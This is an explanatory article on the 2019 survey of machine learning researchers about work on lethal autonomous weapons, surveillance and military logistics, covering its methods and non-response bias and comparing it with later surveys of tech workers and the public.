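# The 2019 survey of machine learning researchers on military AI and lethal autonomous weapons

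## How the survey was done

In a survey of machine learning researchers in autumn 2019, 58% of those asked strongly opposed colleagues' work on lethal autonomous weapons, which can pick targets and fire on their own once a human switches them on. Only 6% strongly opposed work on software for military logistics. Thirty-one percent said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation began working on lethal autonomous weapons.

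*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) presented these results in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research. The six authors worked at Cornell University, the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford and Perry World House, a policy centre of the University of Pennsylvania. Their funders included the Minerva Research Initiative, through which the US Department of Defense pays for social science. The military questions were part of a longer questionnaire that also covered trust in companies and governments, AI safety, publication habits, forecasts of AI progress and plans to move abroad.

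The authors thought machine learning researchers' views mattered, even though researchers do not decide what an army buys. People with these skills can choose whom they work for, and they are close enough to the technology to notice dangers early and warn others. Communities of experts had helped form the norms for nuclear weapons and for chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damage the ozone layer, and the authors expected machine learning researchers to play a similar part. They also had in mind Google's departure from Project Maven, a US Department of Defense computer vision project, after employees protested in 2018.

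### The sample

The team invited researchers who had published at the 2018 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, the two largest general conferences in machine learning. It also invited a group who had published at the same conferences in 2015 and answered a survey about forecasts in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported that earlier survey, and Zhang and Allan Dafoe worked on both surveys. The team emailed 3,030 researchers, and 524 of them (17%) completed at least part of the questionnaire between 16 September and 13 October 2019. The median completion time was 17 minutes. A lottery gave one respondent in ten a $250 gift card. The team preregistered its analysis by filing the plan in a public archive in advance, which makes it harder to pick out the most striking comparisons afterwards.

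*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper on the forecasting questions, gives slightly different figures: 2,652 authors from the 2018 conferences and 352 people from the 2016 survey, of whom 84 replied. It reports a response rate of 20%, which is the 524 responses divided by the number of 2018 authors alone. It also reports that a technical error left some questions out for part of the sample, but does not specify which ones. The team sent the affected respondents a corrected version, which they completed in March 2020, so a few answers may have been given about five months after the rest.

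The published counts for the military questions are 306 respondents for weapons, 289 for surveillance and 281 for logistics. Each person saw two of these applications, so 438 of the 524 people received them. For groups of this size, the ordinary margin of error on a percentage is at most about six points either way.

A list of conference authors also covers only part of the field. The researchers who ran the survey warn that it leans towards theoretical work and may underrepresent industry researchers who concentrate on products. It may also miss people who work on AI by methods other than machine learning. Any shortage of product researchers probably matters more for the military questions than for most others in the survey, because they would do much of the work if a company signed a defence contract.

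### The military questions

Each respondent saw a random two of the three applications, in random order. For each one, Zhang and colleagues asked whether the respondent supported or opposed researchers working on its development, and added a sentence of explanation:

- Lethal autonomous weapons, for use by the military, were systems that a human activates and that are then "capable of targeting and firing on their own".
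- Surveillance technologies were for intelligence agencies, which could use AI to expand their capacity to analyse image, video, sound and text data.
- Logistics algorithms were to optimise storage and transport for the military. The explanation added purchasing, and gave weapons and food as examples of the goods.

Respondents answered on a five-point scale from -2 (strongly oppose) through 0 (neither support nor oppose) to 2 (strongly support), or chose "I don't know". To calculate average scores, the survey team replaced "I don't know" and blank answers with the overall average. This doesn't change the average, but it makes the margin of error a little too narrow. Only 14 of the 306 answers on weapons were replaced, so the effect there is negligible.

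The applications each respondent saw were chosen at random, so differences in who answered about each one cannot explain a gap between weapons and logistics. Contrast may still explain part of it, since someone who has just read about weapons that fire on their own may find a stock-keeping program harmless by comparison. Random ordering spreads this effect across the applications but does not remove it. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a critique of the use of surveys in AI research, lists such order effects among the common sources of error, along with question wording and the wish to give answers that others will approve of. Earlier questions may also have primed some respondents. In the printed questionnaire, the military section follows questions about trust in various institutions, including national militaries, and about the importance of various issues, including treaties to prevent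 the misuse of lethal autonomous weapons, though each respondent saw only a few randomly chosen items from each list.

The follow-up question went only to opponents, the respondents who somewhat or strongly opposed work on an application. They had to suppose that their own organisation had decided to research it, and to pick the actions they would take. The options were:

- nothing
- actively avoid working on the project
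- express concern to a superior involved in the decision
- sign a petition against the decision
- take part in a public protest
- speak out anonymously to the media or online
- speak out publicly to the media or online
- resign or threaten to resign
- other, with space to write.

Respondents could choose several actions. The last named action combined resigning with threatening to resign, although a person can threaten to resign as a way of bargaining and then stay. The answers therefore don't show how many respondents would leave and how many would only threaten to. A third of respondents were still enrolled in a PhD, and for them "resign from your job" may have meant giving up a degree, or may hardly have applied.

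Only respondents who opposed an application were asked the follow-up about what actions they would take. When the authors report these actions as a share of everyone asked about the application, they in effect count the other respondents as taking no action, although someone who felt neutral about surveillance research in general might still refuse to do it personally. The follow-up had 225 respondents for weapons, 115 for surveillance and only 40 for logistics, so a percentage for logistics can be off by about 15 points through chance alone.

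All of these questions concerned the country where the respondent spent the most time doing research. Respondents picked that country from a list early in the questionnaire, and its name appeared in the later questions. A researcher in Toronto, for example, gave an opinion on researchers in Canada working for the Canadian military. The survey did not ask respondents about the same work for a rival power. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021), which used the same survey to study migration, reports 209 respondents in the United States, 54 in the United Kingdom, 25 in France and 21 in China, with the country unknown for 72. The questions were therefore most often about the American military.

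The military in question was not necessarily that of the respondent's own country. Among respondents with traceable backgrounds, 39% had taken their first degree in Asia, but only 12% worked there. Many respondents were therefore judging work for the military of a country they had moved to. A Chinese or Indian citizen in California may oppose such work for different reasons than an American colleague, and the question's wording doesn't distinguish between the two.

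Of the three applications in the survey, logistics was the only military use other than weapons, because the surveillance question was about intelligence agencies. The survey did not cover software that finds or proposes targets for a human to approve, decision support for battlefield commanders, or cyber operations. These uses lie between autonomous weapons and logistics, and opinion on them could fall anywhere between the two results. The definition of the weapons was also broad enough to include both a drone that hunts people and a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, so respondents may have pictured different weapons.

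Another question came closer to this middle ground. The authors described Project Maven as a Department of Defense project that develops computer vision "to support military operations" and mentioned that some Google employees had voiced ethical concerns. They then asked respondents whether they supported or opposed Google's decision not to renew its contract. Mentioning the employees' concerns without any argument for renewing the contract may have tilted the answers somewhat towards support for the decision.

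### The people who did not answer

Five of every six people invited did not reply, which is common in surveys of this kind. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a later and much larger survey, had a response rate of 15%. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) had a response rate of 6.2% among AI researchers, even with the equivalent of $50 for each respondent. A low response rate makes a result wrong only if the people who reply hold different views from those who do not, an error known as non-response bias.

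The error from non-response depends on the response rate and on how much the views of respondents and non-respondents differ. Among respondents, 58% strongly opposed work on autonomous weapons. If the figure among non-respondents were 40%, to take an illustrative number, then with a 17% response rate the figure for everyone invited would be 0.17 × 58 + 0.83 × 40, or about 43%. If both groups held the same views, it would be 58%. Non-respondents outnumbered respondents almost five to one, and the usual margins of error do not account for their views.

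To look for such a bias, Zhang and colleagues gathered public information on their respondents and on a random sample of 446 people who had not replied.

| Trait | Respondents | Non-respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Work in academia | 80% | 68% |
| Work in industry | 35% | 36% |
| Enrolled in a PhD | 33% | 20% |
| Mean h-index | 14.4 | 19.7 |
| Male | 91% | 89% |
| Work in North America | 54% | 59% |

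The respondents were more junior than the people who did not reply and more likely to work in academia, though some people work in both academia and industry. In an analysis of all the traits together, work in academia and the h-index (the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each) still predicted who replied. The differences in sex and region were small enough to be due to chance.

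The authors said they saw no evidence of "concerning levels of response bias". That is a fair reading for the traits they measured. The surplus of academics, in particular, can hardly have changed the result on weapons, because academics and industry researchers gave almost the same average answer. But the comparison cannot show whether non-respondents thought differently about military work, which is the most important question. Two researchers of the same age, sex, workplace and citation record can disagree entirely about weapons, and the one with strong feelings may be more likely to open a questionnaire on the ethics and governance of AI.

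*Hybrid Panels* (2026) gives an example from another setting, a study of how likely people were to join a survey panel combining human participants with AI. Those who said they were likely to join did not differ in education from those who said they were unlikely to, but they had a clearly more positive attitude to AI (an average of 3.63 against 3.13). A check on education alone would have missed this difference. The groups did differ in gender and politics, and the study measured willingness rather than actual participation, so it shows how such a bias can go undetected but not that this happened in the 2019 survey.

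There are better defences against response bias, though none is complete. One is to leave the subject out of the invitation, so that interest in it can't affect who takes part. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* told the experts it invited only that the survey was related to AI. Another is to follow up with people who did not reply. Müller and Bostrom (2016) did this for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, a poll of experts on the future of AI, by pressing a random set of non-respondents to answer. This tests opinions directly, at least for those who then answer. The check in the 2019 survey used only public traits, and it leaves the direction of any bias unknown. People who objected to military work may have been keener to take part, or people with senior posts and strong objections may have been too busy.

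Zhang and colleagues had promised their respondents privacy, and in such a small field a few personal details could identify someone. They therefore withheld the individual answers and published breakdowns by place of first degree and type of workplace. Readers can use these to adjust the average scores for the overrepresentation of academics, but not for the underrepresentation of highly cited researchers, because the tables do not show that group's views on military work separately.

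## What researchers thought and what they said they would do

### Opinions on the three applications

Nearly three-quarters of the researchers asked about lethal autonomous weapons opposed colleagues' work on them, and most of these opponents felt strongly. Opinion on surveillance work was divided. Supporters of logistics work outnumbered opponents three to one. The percentages below are calculated from the counts that Zhang and colleagues published.

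| Answer | Lethal autonomous weapons (306 asked) | Surveillance technologies (289 asked) | Logistics algorithms (281 asked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly oppose | 58% | 20% | 6% |
| Somewhat oppose | 16% | 21% | 8% |
| Neither support nor oppose | 14% | 26% | 36% |
| Somewhat support | 7% | 22% | 24% |
| Strongly support | 1% | 7% | 20% |
| Don't know or no answer | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Average (-2 to 2) | -1.30 | -0.27 | 0.46 |

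In total, 74% of respondents opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons and 7% supported it. Only two of the 306 strongly supported it. The paper describes respondents as "overwhelmingly opposed", which is fair, although about a quarter did not express opposition. For surveillance, 41% were opposed and 28% in support, while for logistics 14% were opposed and 44% in support.

The averages for surveillance and logistics are both fairly close to zero, but for different reasons. On surveillance, 69% of respondents took a side, and the two sides partly cancelled out. On logistics, the most common answer was neutral, and few people objected. A company that took on logistics work would therefore have met little resistance from researchers like these, while surveillance work would have divided them.

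### Differences between groups

Zhang and colleagues also published averages by place of first degree and type of workplace. The number in brackets is the standard error, a measure of how far an average may be off by chance. A group's true average probably lies within two standard errors of the published one.

| Group | Weapons | Surveillance | Logistics | People behind each average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
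| First degree from the US | -1.24 (0.13) | -0.34 (0.14) | 0.77 (0.13) | 65–68 |
| First degree from China | -0.89 (0.19) | 0.21 (0.20) | 0.38 (0.13) | 40–43 |
| First degree from Europe | -1.46 (0.09) | -0.52 (0.14) | 0.22 (0.15) | 62–83 |
| First degree from Asia, including China | -1.13 (0.11) | -0.03 (0.13) | 0.53 (0.09) | 92–101 |
| Work in academia | -1.31 (0.06) | -0.19 (0.08) | 0.48 (0.07) | 204–234 |
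| Work in industry | -1.29 (0.11) | -0.54 (0.14) | 0.47 (0.12) | 77–82 |

Every group ranked the applications in the same order, with weapons the least acceptable and logistics the most. The groups differed in how strongly they felt, but some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. A difference between two averages is unlikely to be due to chance if it is more than about twice its standard error, which is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors of the two averages.

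On weapons, respondents with a first degree from China were 0.57 points less opposed than those with one from Europe (standard error 0.21), so the gap is probably real. The gap with respondents whose first degree was American was 0.35 (standard error 0.23), which could easily be chance. The Chinese group had only 41 people, so its true average on weapons could be from about -1.3 (the same as the whole sample) to about -0.5. Most of the group worked outside China, so their answers are poor evidence of what researchers in China thought about weapons for the Chinese military.

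The gap between average ratings for weapons and logistics work was widest among respondents with an American first degree, at two points, compared with 1.7 for the European group and 1.3 for the Chinese group. The American group was clearly more favourable to logistics work than the European group (0.77 against 0.22), but their views on weapons were not reliably different.

Academics and industry researchers gave almost identical answers on weapons and logistics. Industry researchers were more opposed to surveillance, by 0.35 points with a standard error of about 0.16. This is just over the usual threshold for statistical significance, but with this many possible comparisons, one or two gaps of that size will tend to appear by chance. Some respondents also belonged to both groups. The difference is worth checking in a new sample, but it is weak evidence on its own.

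### Project Maven, trust in the military and treaties

Of the 453 people counted for the question about Project Maven, 59% supported Google's decision not to renew its contract, including 38% who supported it strongly. Nine percent opposed the decision and 23% were neutral. The question's wording may have favoured Google's decision somewhat, but probably not enough to explain a majority of six to one among those who took a side.

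People who opposed work on autonomous weapons were also more likely to support Google's withdrawal from Project Maven. For each step towards opposition on the five-point weapons scale, support for the withdrawal was about 0.47 points higher, also on a five-point scale. The difference was almost the same (0.44) after adjusting for sex, place of study, place of work and type of employer. Someone neutral about weapons work had an estimated score of about 0.4 on the Maven question, which indicates slight support for the withdrawal, and someone strongly opposed had a score of about 1.3. Some neutral respondents may have disliked the project itself, while others may have thought that a company should listen to its employees. The questionnaire invited respondents to explain their answer, but the paper does not report their explanations.

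Low trust in the military may be part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how much they would trust various organisations to act in the public's interest if those organisations could strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI. The scale ran from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Researchers working in the United States gave the US military an average of 0.73, which is below "not too much trust". They gave the US government 1.11 and Google 1.36. Respondents who were asked more generally about the military of the country where they worked gave it an average of 0.83.

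The American public's average for the US military was 1.56, about twice as high. That figure comes from a 2018 survey of 2,000 adults published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI, 2019). Of the people who rated the military, 49% had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in it, and 38% had little or none. The public rated only university researchers as highly. The two surveys worded their questions differently. Members of the public rated their confidence in the military to "develop AI" in the public's best interests, while researchers imagined an organisation with power over AI as a whole. The exact gap is therefore uncertain, but its direction is probably right. The researchers rated the United Nations higher than the public did (1.74 compared with 1.06), so they were not simply more suspicious of all institutions.

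Despite their distrust, the researchers surveyed leaned towards supporting work on military logistics. The published tables do not show whether the least trusting respondents were also the most opposed to weapons. Trust scores for smaller groups are of little use here. For example, only 15 respondents with a Chinese first degree and 17 with an American one rated the US military.

Researchers and the public were closer on international treaties. Both groups rated how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage 13 issues carefully over the next ten years, again from 0 to 3. Researchers gave "treaties to prevent the misuse of lethal autonomous weapons" an average of 2.47, and the public gave them 2.58, a gap that could be due to chance. Treaties ranked third for the public and roughly in the middle for researchers, who scored most of the issues at about 2.5. A high score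 does not imply opposition to developing the weapons, because a treaty against misuse could still allow them to be built.

Researchers gave their lowest score, 1.77, to reducing the risks of competition between the United States and China over AI. The public gave this 2.52. The authors warned that respondents may have taken the risks seriously but doubted that "careful management" by companies and governments would help. The low score therefore does not necessarily mean that researchers cared little about the rivalry, which is a common argument for military AI.

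The survey asked about developing the weapons and did not separate development from use. A more recent poll of Americans did separate them. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, reported that 21% supported both developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons, 49% wanted research without deployment, and 13% opposed any research. Some of the researchers who opposed development in 2019 might also have accepted research meant only to understand the weapons or defend against them, but the survey gave them no way to say so.

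### What opponents said they would do

The table gives the actions that opponents of each application chose, first as a share of opponents and then as a share of everyone asked about the application.

| Action | Weapons: opponents (225) | Weapons: all asked (306) | Surveillance: opponents (115) | Surveillance: all asked (289) | Logistics: opponents (40) | Logistics: all asked (281) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
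| Actively avoid the project | 75% | 55% | 74% | 29% | 72% | 10% |
| Express concern to a superior | 69% | 51% | 72% | 29% | 62% | 9% |
| Sign a petition | 61% | 45% | 62% | 25% | 52% | 7% |
| Take part in a public protest | 40% | 29% | 34% | 13% | 22% | 3% |
| Speak out anonymously | 34% | 25% | 33% | 13% | 25% | 4% |
| Speak out publicly | 34% | 25% | 36% | 14% | 22% | 3% |
| Resign or threaten to resign | 42% | 31% | 27% | 11% | 18% | 2% |
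| Nothing | 1% | not given | 3% | not given | 7% | not given |

The follow-up results include one fewer opponent than the opinion results for weapons (225 instead of 226) and three fewer for surveillance. These gaps make no practical difference and are presumably due to a few people skipping the follow-up.

Almost every opponent intended to act, and fewer than 1% of those who opposed weapons work, about two people, chose "nothing". On average, opponents chose 3.6 of the seven actions for weapons, 3.4 for surveillance and 2.8 for logistics. The percentages for each action therefore overlap heavily, and adding them would count the same people several times.

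Avoiding the project, talking to a superior and signing a petition were the three most popular actions for all three applications, and also the least risky for the person taking them. Opponents of surveillance were about as ready to do these things as opponents of weapons, so the large difference between the two applications in the "all asked" columns comes mainly from the number of opponents. An employer whose project had fewer critics would still have faced refusals and complaints from most of them.

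For weapons, resignation was more popular than public protest or speaking to the media, although it could have much worse consequences for the person. For surveillance and logistics, it was the least popular action. This may be because opponents of weapons felt more strongly. Seventy-nine percent of them were strongly opposed, compared with 49% of the opponents of surveillance and 17 of the 40 opponents of logistics.

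Strength of feeling could account for most of the pattern. Suppose that 52% of strong opponents and 3% of mild opponents would resign or threaten to, whatever the application. Then 42% of all opponents would do so over weapons, 27% over surveillance and 24% over logistics. The first two figures match the survey, and the third is within the margin of error for a group of 40. The 52% and 3% rates are hypothetical, because Zhang and colleagues did not publish the actions separately for strong and mild opponents. But they show that the results could arise because more people strongly opposed weapons, without any special readiness to resign over them.

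A quarter of those who opposed colleagues' work on weapons did not say they would avoid such a project themselves. Some may have thought they did not need to choose that option if they were going to resign, or hoped to stop the project before anyone had to work on it. Others may have been willing to take part despite their objections. The published totals do not show which actions people combined, so readers cannot tell these cases apart.

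### How the 31% figure came about

The share who would resign or threaten to resign is the survey's best-known military result, and it depends on two steps. First, 42% of the 225 opponents of weapons work chose this option, which is about 94 people. Second, the authors divided by everyone asked about weapons:

0.42 × 225 / 306 = 0.31

For logistics, the same calculation gives 18% of 40 opponents, which is 7 out of 281 people, or about 2%. For surveillance, it gives 31 out of 289, or 11%. The difference between weapons and logistics is far too large to be due to chance, but the exact figure for logistics is imprecise, since two or three different answers would have changed it noticeably.

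The paper does not give a margin of error for the 31%. For a simple random sample of 306 people, it would be 1.96 × √(0.31 × 0.69 / 306), or about 5 percentage points either way. The result is compatible with a true figure of about 26% to 36% among researchers who would answer such a survey. The same calculation gives a range of about 20% to 30% for the 25% who said they would speak out publicly.

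The second step counts 81 people as taking no action, almost all of them because they never saw the list of actions. This probably matters little for resignation. If one in ten of the 44 neutral respondents would also have resigned or threatened to, the figure would rise from 31% to 32%. It matters more for the milder actions. If half of the neutral respondents would have avoided the project, the share avoiding it would rise from 55% to 62%. For surveillance, where 75 people were neutral, the same assumption would raise that share from 29% to 42%. The percentages of everyone asked are therefore best read as the share who both opposed the work and intended to act.

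The 31% figure covers researchers who said they would resign or threaten to resign, so it doesn't show that 31% would resign. The difference would matter a great deal to an employer, who could keep a researcher who had only threatened to resign by dropping the project.

In their 2022 summary of the survey, Zhang and colleagues again wrote that "31% of researchers" would resign or threaten to, and described this figure as "in absolute terms". That distinguishes it from the 42% of opponents, but the 31% still describes only people who replied to the survey.

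The response rate was 17%, so if none of the non-respondents would resign or threaten to, the share among everyone contacted would be 0.17 × 31%, or about 5%. If all of the non-respondents would, the share would be 88%. Both extremes are implausible, and neither appears in the paper. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to say they would resign or threaten to, the share would be about 18%. Even the lowest value would mean about 160 of the 3,030 researchers contacted, assuming that respondents who skipped the weapons question had the same intentions as those who answered it.

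## How other surveys compare

Two surveys of American technology workers, conducted in 2020 and 2021, found more favorable views of military AI than the 2019 survey did. They covered a different group of people, but most of the difference in results probably comes from the questions. When researchers asked about something close to an autonomous weapon, the answers were close to those of 2019.

### AI professionals and the Pentagon

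Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, asked AI professionals about working for the US Department of Defense. The title combines two respondents' reasons for and against such work. The authors wrote the paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They used LinkedIn to find people with skills such as machine learning or computer vision at companies in six US metropolitan areas. Between March and May 2020 they emailed about 4,000 of them and received 160 responses (4%), some incomplete. Most respondents (62%) worked at companies with more than 10,000 employees.

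About 38% of respondents felt positive about working on an AI project with Defense Department funding, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter were negative. Only 140 people answered this question, so the margin of error is about eight points. The result looks much more like the 2019 answers on logistics (44% in support, 36% neutral, 14% opposed) than those on weapons. Respondents had to imagine the project themselves, and it could have been almost anything from payroll software to target recognition.

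A later CSET note gives different figures for this survey: 164 responses, a 1.4% response rate and a date of 2019. That rate would mean about 11,700 invitations. The note doesn't explain the discrepancy and refers readers to the original report for the sampling method, so the original figures are safer to use.

Aiken and colleagues also ran an experiment in which each respondent read one of five descriptions of a Defense Department contract that the respondent's own company was considering bidding on. Two of the contracts were for predicting extreme weather to help disaster relief, either in the United States or worldwide with allies. Two were for augmented reality headsets to "enhance soldier effectiveness in the battlefield", with or without allies. The fifth was for AI in the department's back-office operations.

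Of the 21 people who read about US disaster relief, 86% were willing to work on the project, as were 81% of the 26 who read about the worldwide version. Of the 19 who read about the US battlefield project, 42% were willing. Because these groups are so small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 65% to 95% for US disaster relief and from about 23% to 64% for the US battlefield project. The difference between disaster relief and battlefield work is probably real, especially since it also appears when the US and allied versions are combined, but its size is very uncertain. Involving allies made no detectable difference.

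Across all five contracts, 64% of respondents were willing, which implies about 55% for the back-office and allied battlefield projects combined. Average willingness was 0.9 points higher for disaster relief than for the battlefield project and 0.6 points higher than for the back-office project, so office software scored closer to battlefield headsets than to weather prediction. This is surprising given the 2019 result for logistics. It may be due to chance, since only 25 people read about the back-office project, or office software may have sounded dull.

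Aiken and colleagues asked people about their own willingness to do the work, which depends on practical matters, such as how dull the work is, as well as ethics. From a list of attractions, respondents most often picked interesting problems. The most common drawback was discomfort with how the department might use the work, but many also picked paperwork, security clearances and limits on publishing. Someone could refuse a contract because of the paperwork without objecting to the work itself, or accept one for its unusual data despite misgivings. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked whether respondents supported other researchers' work, so these practical considerations had less influence on the answers.

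#### What they would do about a bid

Aiken and colleagues took their list of possible actions from the 2019 survey and added two supportive ones: expressing interest in the project and speaking out in favour of it. They also asked everyone what they would do, whereas the 2019 survey asked only opponents. Across the five contracts, 36% said they would express interest, 24% would do nothing and 20% would avoid the project. The least popular choices were public protest, resigning or threatening to resign, and speaking out publicly against the bid.

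The low interest in resigning is consistent with the 2019 survey, in which 31% chose resignation as a response to autonomous weapons. Of the 118 people in the experiment, 47 read about disaster relief and 25 about back-office software, and hardly anyone would resign over either. Even if one in ten of the other 46, who read about headsets, had been ready to resign, that would have been only about five people. The employer in the experiment was also still considering a bid, while in the 2019 question it had already decided to go ahead. A threat to resign makes more sense once other objections have failed.

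For the battlefield and back-office contracts, most of the actions respondents chose opposed the bid. This is weaker evidence of opposition than it may seem, because the list had seven ways to oppose the bid and only two to support it, and an employee who opposed it could choose several.

### Software engineers and lethal force

*Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by the non-profit research institute RAND, reported a larger survey of software engineers and other technical staff. RAND received 1,178 responses between December 2020 and April 2021 (Edwards, 2022, *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley*). The respondents were employees of three large Silicon Valley technology companies, alumni of leading computer science departments, and engineers at defence contractors. The response rate was about 1.1%, so RAND must have contacted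 roughly 107,000 people.

The Department of Defense paid for the survey. In its request for official approval, *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies*, the department said it wanted to know whether a divide with software engineers might cut it off from the best talent. It planned for about 4,000 questionnaires, completed online without payment. In a recruitment plan with the same title as the final report, RAND researcher Ryseff named Google, Microsoft and Amazon as the companies to approach. He also planned to include students, aerospace engineers and a sample of the general public.

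RAND described ways in which the US military might use AI and asked respondents how comfortable they were with each. The scenarios varied in their distance from the battlefield, in how destructive the action was and in how closely people supervised the AI. Respondents were "overwhelmingly comfortable" with uses that were protective or away from the battlefield, as the later CSET note recounts. RAND put four uses in this category:

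- auditing financial transactions
- helping in natural disasters
- using force to intercept unmanned weapons
- optimising battlefield supply chains.

The supply chain scenario resembles the logistics algorithms in the 2019 survey, and respondents reacted to it similarly mildly. The scenario about intercepting unmanned weapons is more informative because it involves force against a machine. Opposition in 2019 might have been lower if Zhang and colleagues had asked about such systems separately.

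Opinion changed when the AI could kill without supervision: 71% of RAND's respondents were uncomfortable with that use. In 2019, 74% of machine learning researchers opposed work on autonomous weapons. The similarity is partly coincidence, because being uncomfortable with a use is different from opposing its development, but the engineers, like the researchers, were clearly not relaxed about this use.

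Discomfort was less widespread for lethal uses in general. About a third of the respondents from the three Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with them, according to RAND's summary, which Argentina's national defence university (UNDEF) reposted in *La inteligencia artificial (IA) es clave para el ejército de EEUU*. Human supervision probably explains the gap, since RAND also asked about cases where the AI recommended lethal force and a person decided. A third is still a large minority for a company that needs its engineers' cooperation, even if RAND was right to conclude that there was no "unbridgeable divide" between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon.

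Nearly 90% of these engineers thought military force was justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies against foreign aggression. If that figure and the 71% apply to the same respondents, at least 60% of them accepted defensive war and were also uncomfortable with unsupervised lethal AI. More than three-quarters of each group saw China and Russia as serious threats. The groups differed more in military service. Almost 20% of the engineers at defence contractors had served in the armed forces, compared with less than 2% of the Silicon Valley respondents.

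### Different people or different questions

There are good reasons to expect different answers from these groups. The 2019 respondents were mostly academics and worked in many countries. The later surveys covered people in American industry, where a defence contract may be ordinary business. In the CSET survey, 63% of respondents worked for a company that had held a Defense Department contract since 2015. People with strong objections to defence work may have avoided such companies.

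The evidence suggests that these differences mattered less than the questions the surveys asked. Academics and industry researchers held similar views on weapons and logistics in 2019, and in the CSET survey, people whose current employer had held a defence contract were no more positive about such work than other respondents. Respondents who said they had worked somewhere with defence funding were more positive, particularly if they had worked on the project themselves, but they may have taken the job because they already approved of it.

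The answers on trust also suggest that the AI professionals surveyed by Aiken and colleagues were not much friendlier to the military than the 2019 researchers. Their trust in various institutions to develop AI in the public's interest was similar to that of the 2019 researchers. Both groups had little trust in the US government and none in the Chinese government, and they gave large American technology companies similar scores. Only a minority of the AI professionals trusted the US military.

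By contrast, changing the application produced large differences within a single survey. In the 2019 survey, opposition was about five times as high for autonomous weapons as for logistics, and in the CSET experiment, willingness was half as high for battlefield headsets as for disaster relief. The same people will therefore express much less resistance when asked about defence work in general than when asked about weapons.

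Low response rates leave some doubt about this explanation. Non-response bias could be even larger at response rates of 4% or 1.1% than at the 17% of 2019. Aiken and colleagues tried an invitation that did not mention defence or security, and the response rate stayed between 3% and 4%. That is mildly reassuring, but each pilot mailing went to about 300 people and got only around ten responses, too few to show whether the new wording attracted people with different views. The Defense Department took the opposite approach for the RAND survey, planning to reduce non-response bias mainly by emphasising how important the topic was to software engineers. This may have encouraged people with strong opinions on either side to respond, while others may have ignored the invitation because they distrusted the military.

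### The general public

Public opinion on military AI also depends heavily on whether a machine makes the decision to kill. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries (the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Finland). The polling company Ipsos collected the answers in January 2026. The survey described six uses of military AI, combining two levels of lethality with three levels of automation: AI that supports a human decision, AI that acts with a human in the loop, and AI that acts by itself.

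Support was higher for non-lethal uses than for lethal ones and fell as automation increased. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in all nine countries. This design covers much of the range between weapons and logistics that the 2019 survey left out, but for the public rather than researchers.

Jungherr and colleagues then compared possible reasons for these opinions. Belief that AI is beneficial best predicted support across the six uses, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy. The belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions was related to respondents' views on fully autonomous lethal force, but had only a limited connection with their views on the other uses. Opposition to autonomous weapons is therefore a poor guide to someone's view of military AI as a whole, which is consistent with the 2019 researchers' tolerance of logistics uses. Jungherr and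 colleagues had expected people who saw greater risks in AI to be less supportive, but found the opposite. They suggest that some people see military AI as dangerous but necessary.

Americans have said much the same in national polls. Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 US adults online for ITIF on 25 February 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. Of those surveyed, 79% said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans. Three-quarters thought AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. Rocco's *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* describes a separate poll by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in which 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve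 meaningful human judgment.

Some people who wanted a human to decide still supported work on the weapons. In the Morning Consult poll, 71% agreed that the United States should research and develop AI-controlled weapons to understand them and defend against enemies, even if it chose not to deploy them. That wording gave respondents two reasons to agree, which probably raised the figure.

Support for military AI can also depend on what adversaries are doing. In an older US poll by Brookings, a Washington think tank, 30% supported developing AI for warfare, rising to 45% if adversaries were already developing it. AI professionals who disliked defence work seemed less influenced by foreign threats. In the CSET survey, only 9% of the 33 people with negative views said a greater foreign threat would make them more willing to work on a Defense Department project, compared with 40% of the 53 with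 positive views. Of those with negative views, 45% said they would be more willing if the work was administrative or had no combat use.

### No measure of change since 2019

No survey of AI researchers published from 2023 to 2026 appears to have repeated the 2019 military questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a much larger survey, dealt mainly with the pace and effects of AI progress. We therefore can't measure whether researchers have become more or less opposed to military work. They have had reasons to move in either direction. Jungherr and colleagues point to autonomous drones in Ukraine's defence against Russia, which may have persuaded some researchers that such weapons are necessary, and to reports that US air strikes on Iran used AI to select targets and caused civilian casualties.

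The surveys in the table below cannot show a trend because they asked different populations different questions. Measuring a trend would require repeating the 2019 wording with a new sample of authors from the same conferences.

| Survey | Population | Date | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 524 machine learning researchers, 306 of them asked about weapons | September–October 2019 | 17% | Support or oppose researchers' work on lethal autonomous weapons | 74% opposed |
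| Aiken and colleagues | 160 AI professionals at US companies | March–May 2020 | 4% | Feelings about working on an AI project with Defense Department funding | 38% positive, about 40% neutral |
| RAND | 1,178 software engineers and other technical staff in the US | December 2020–April 2021 | About 1.1% | Comfort with unsupervised lethal force by AI | 71% uncomfortable |
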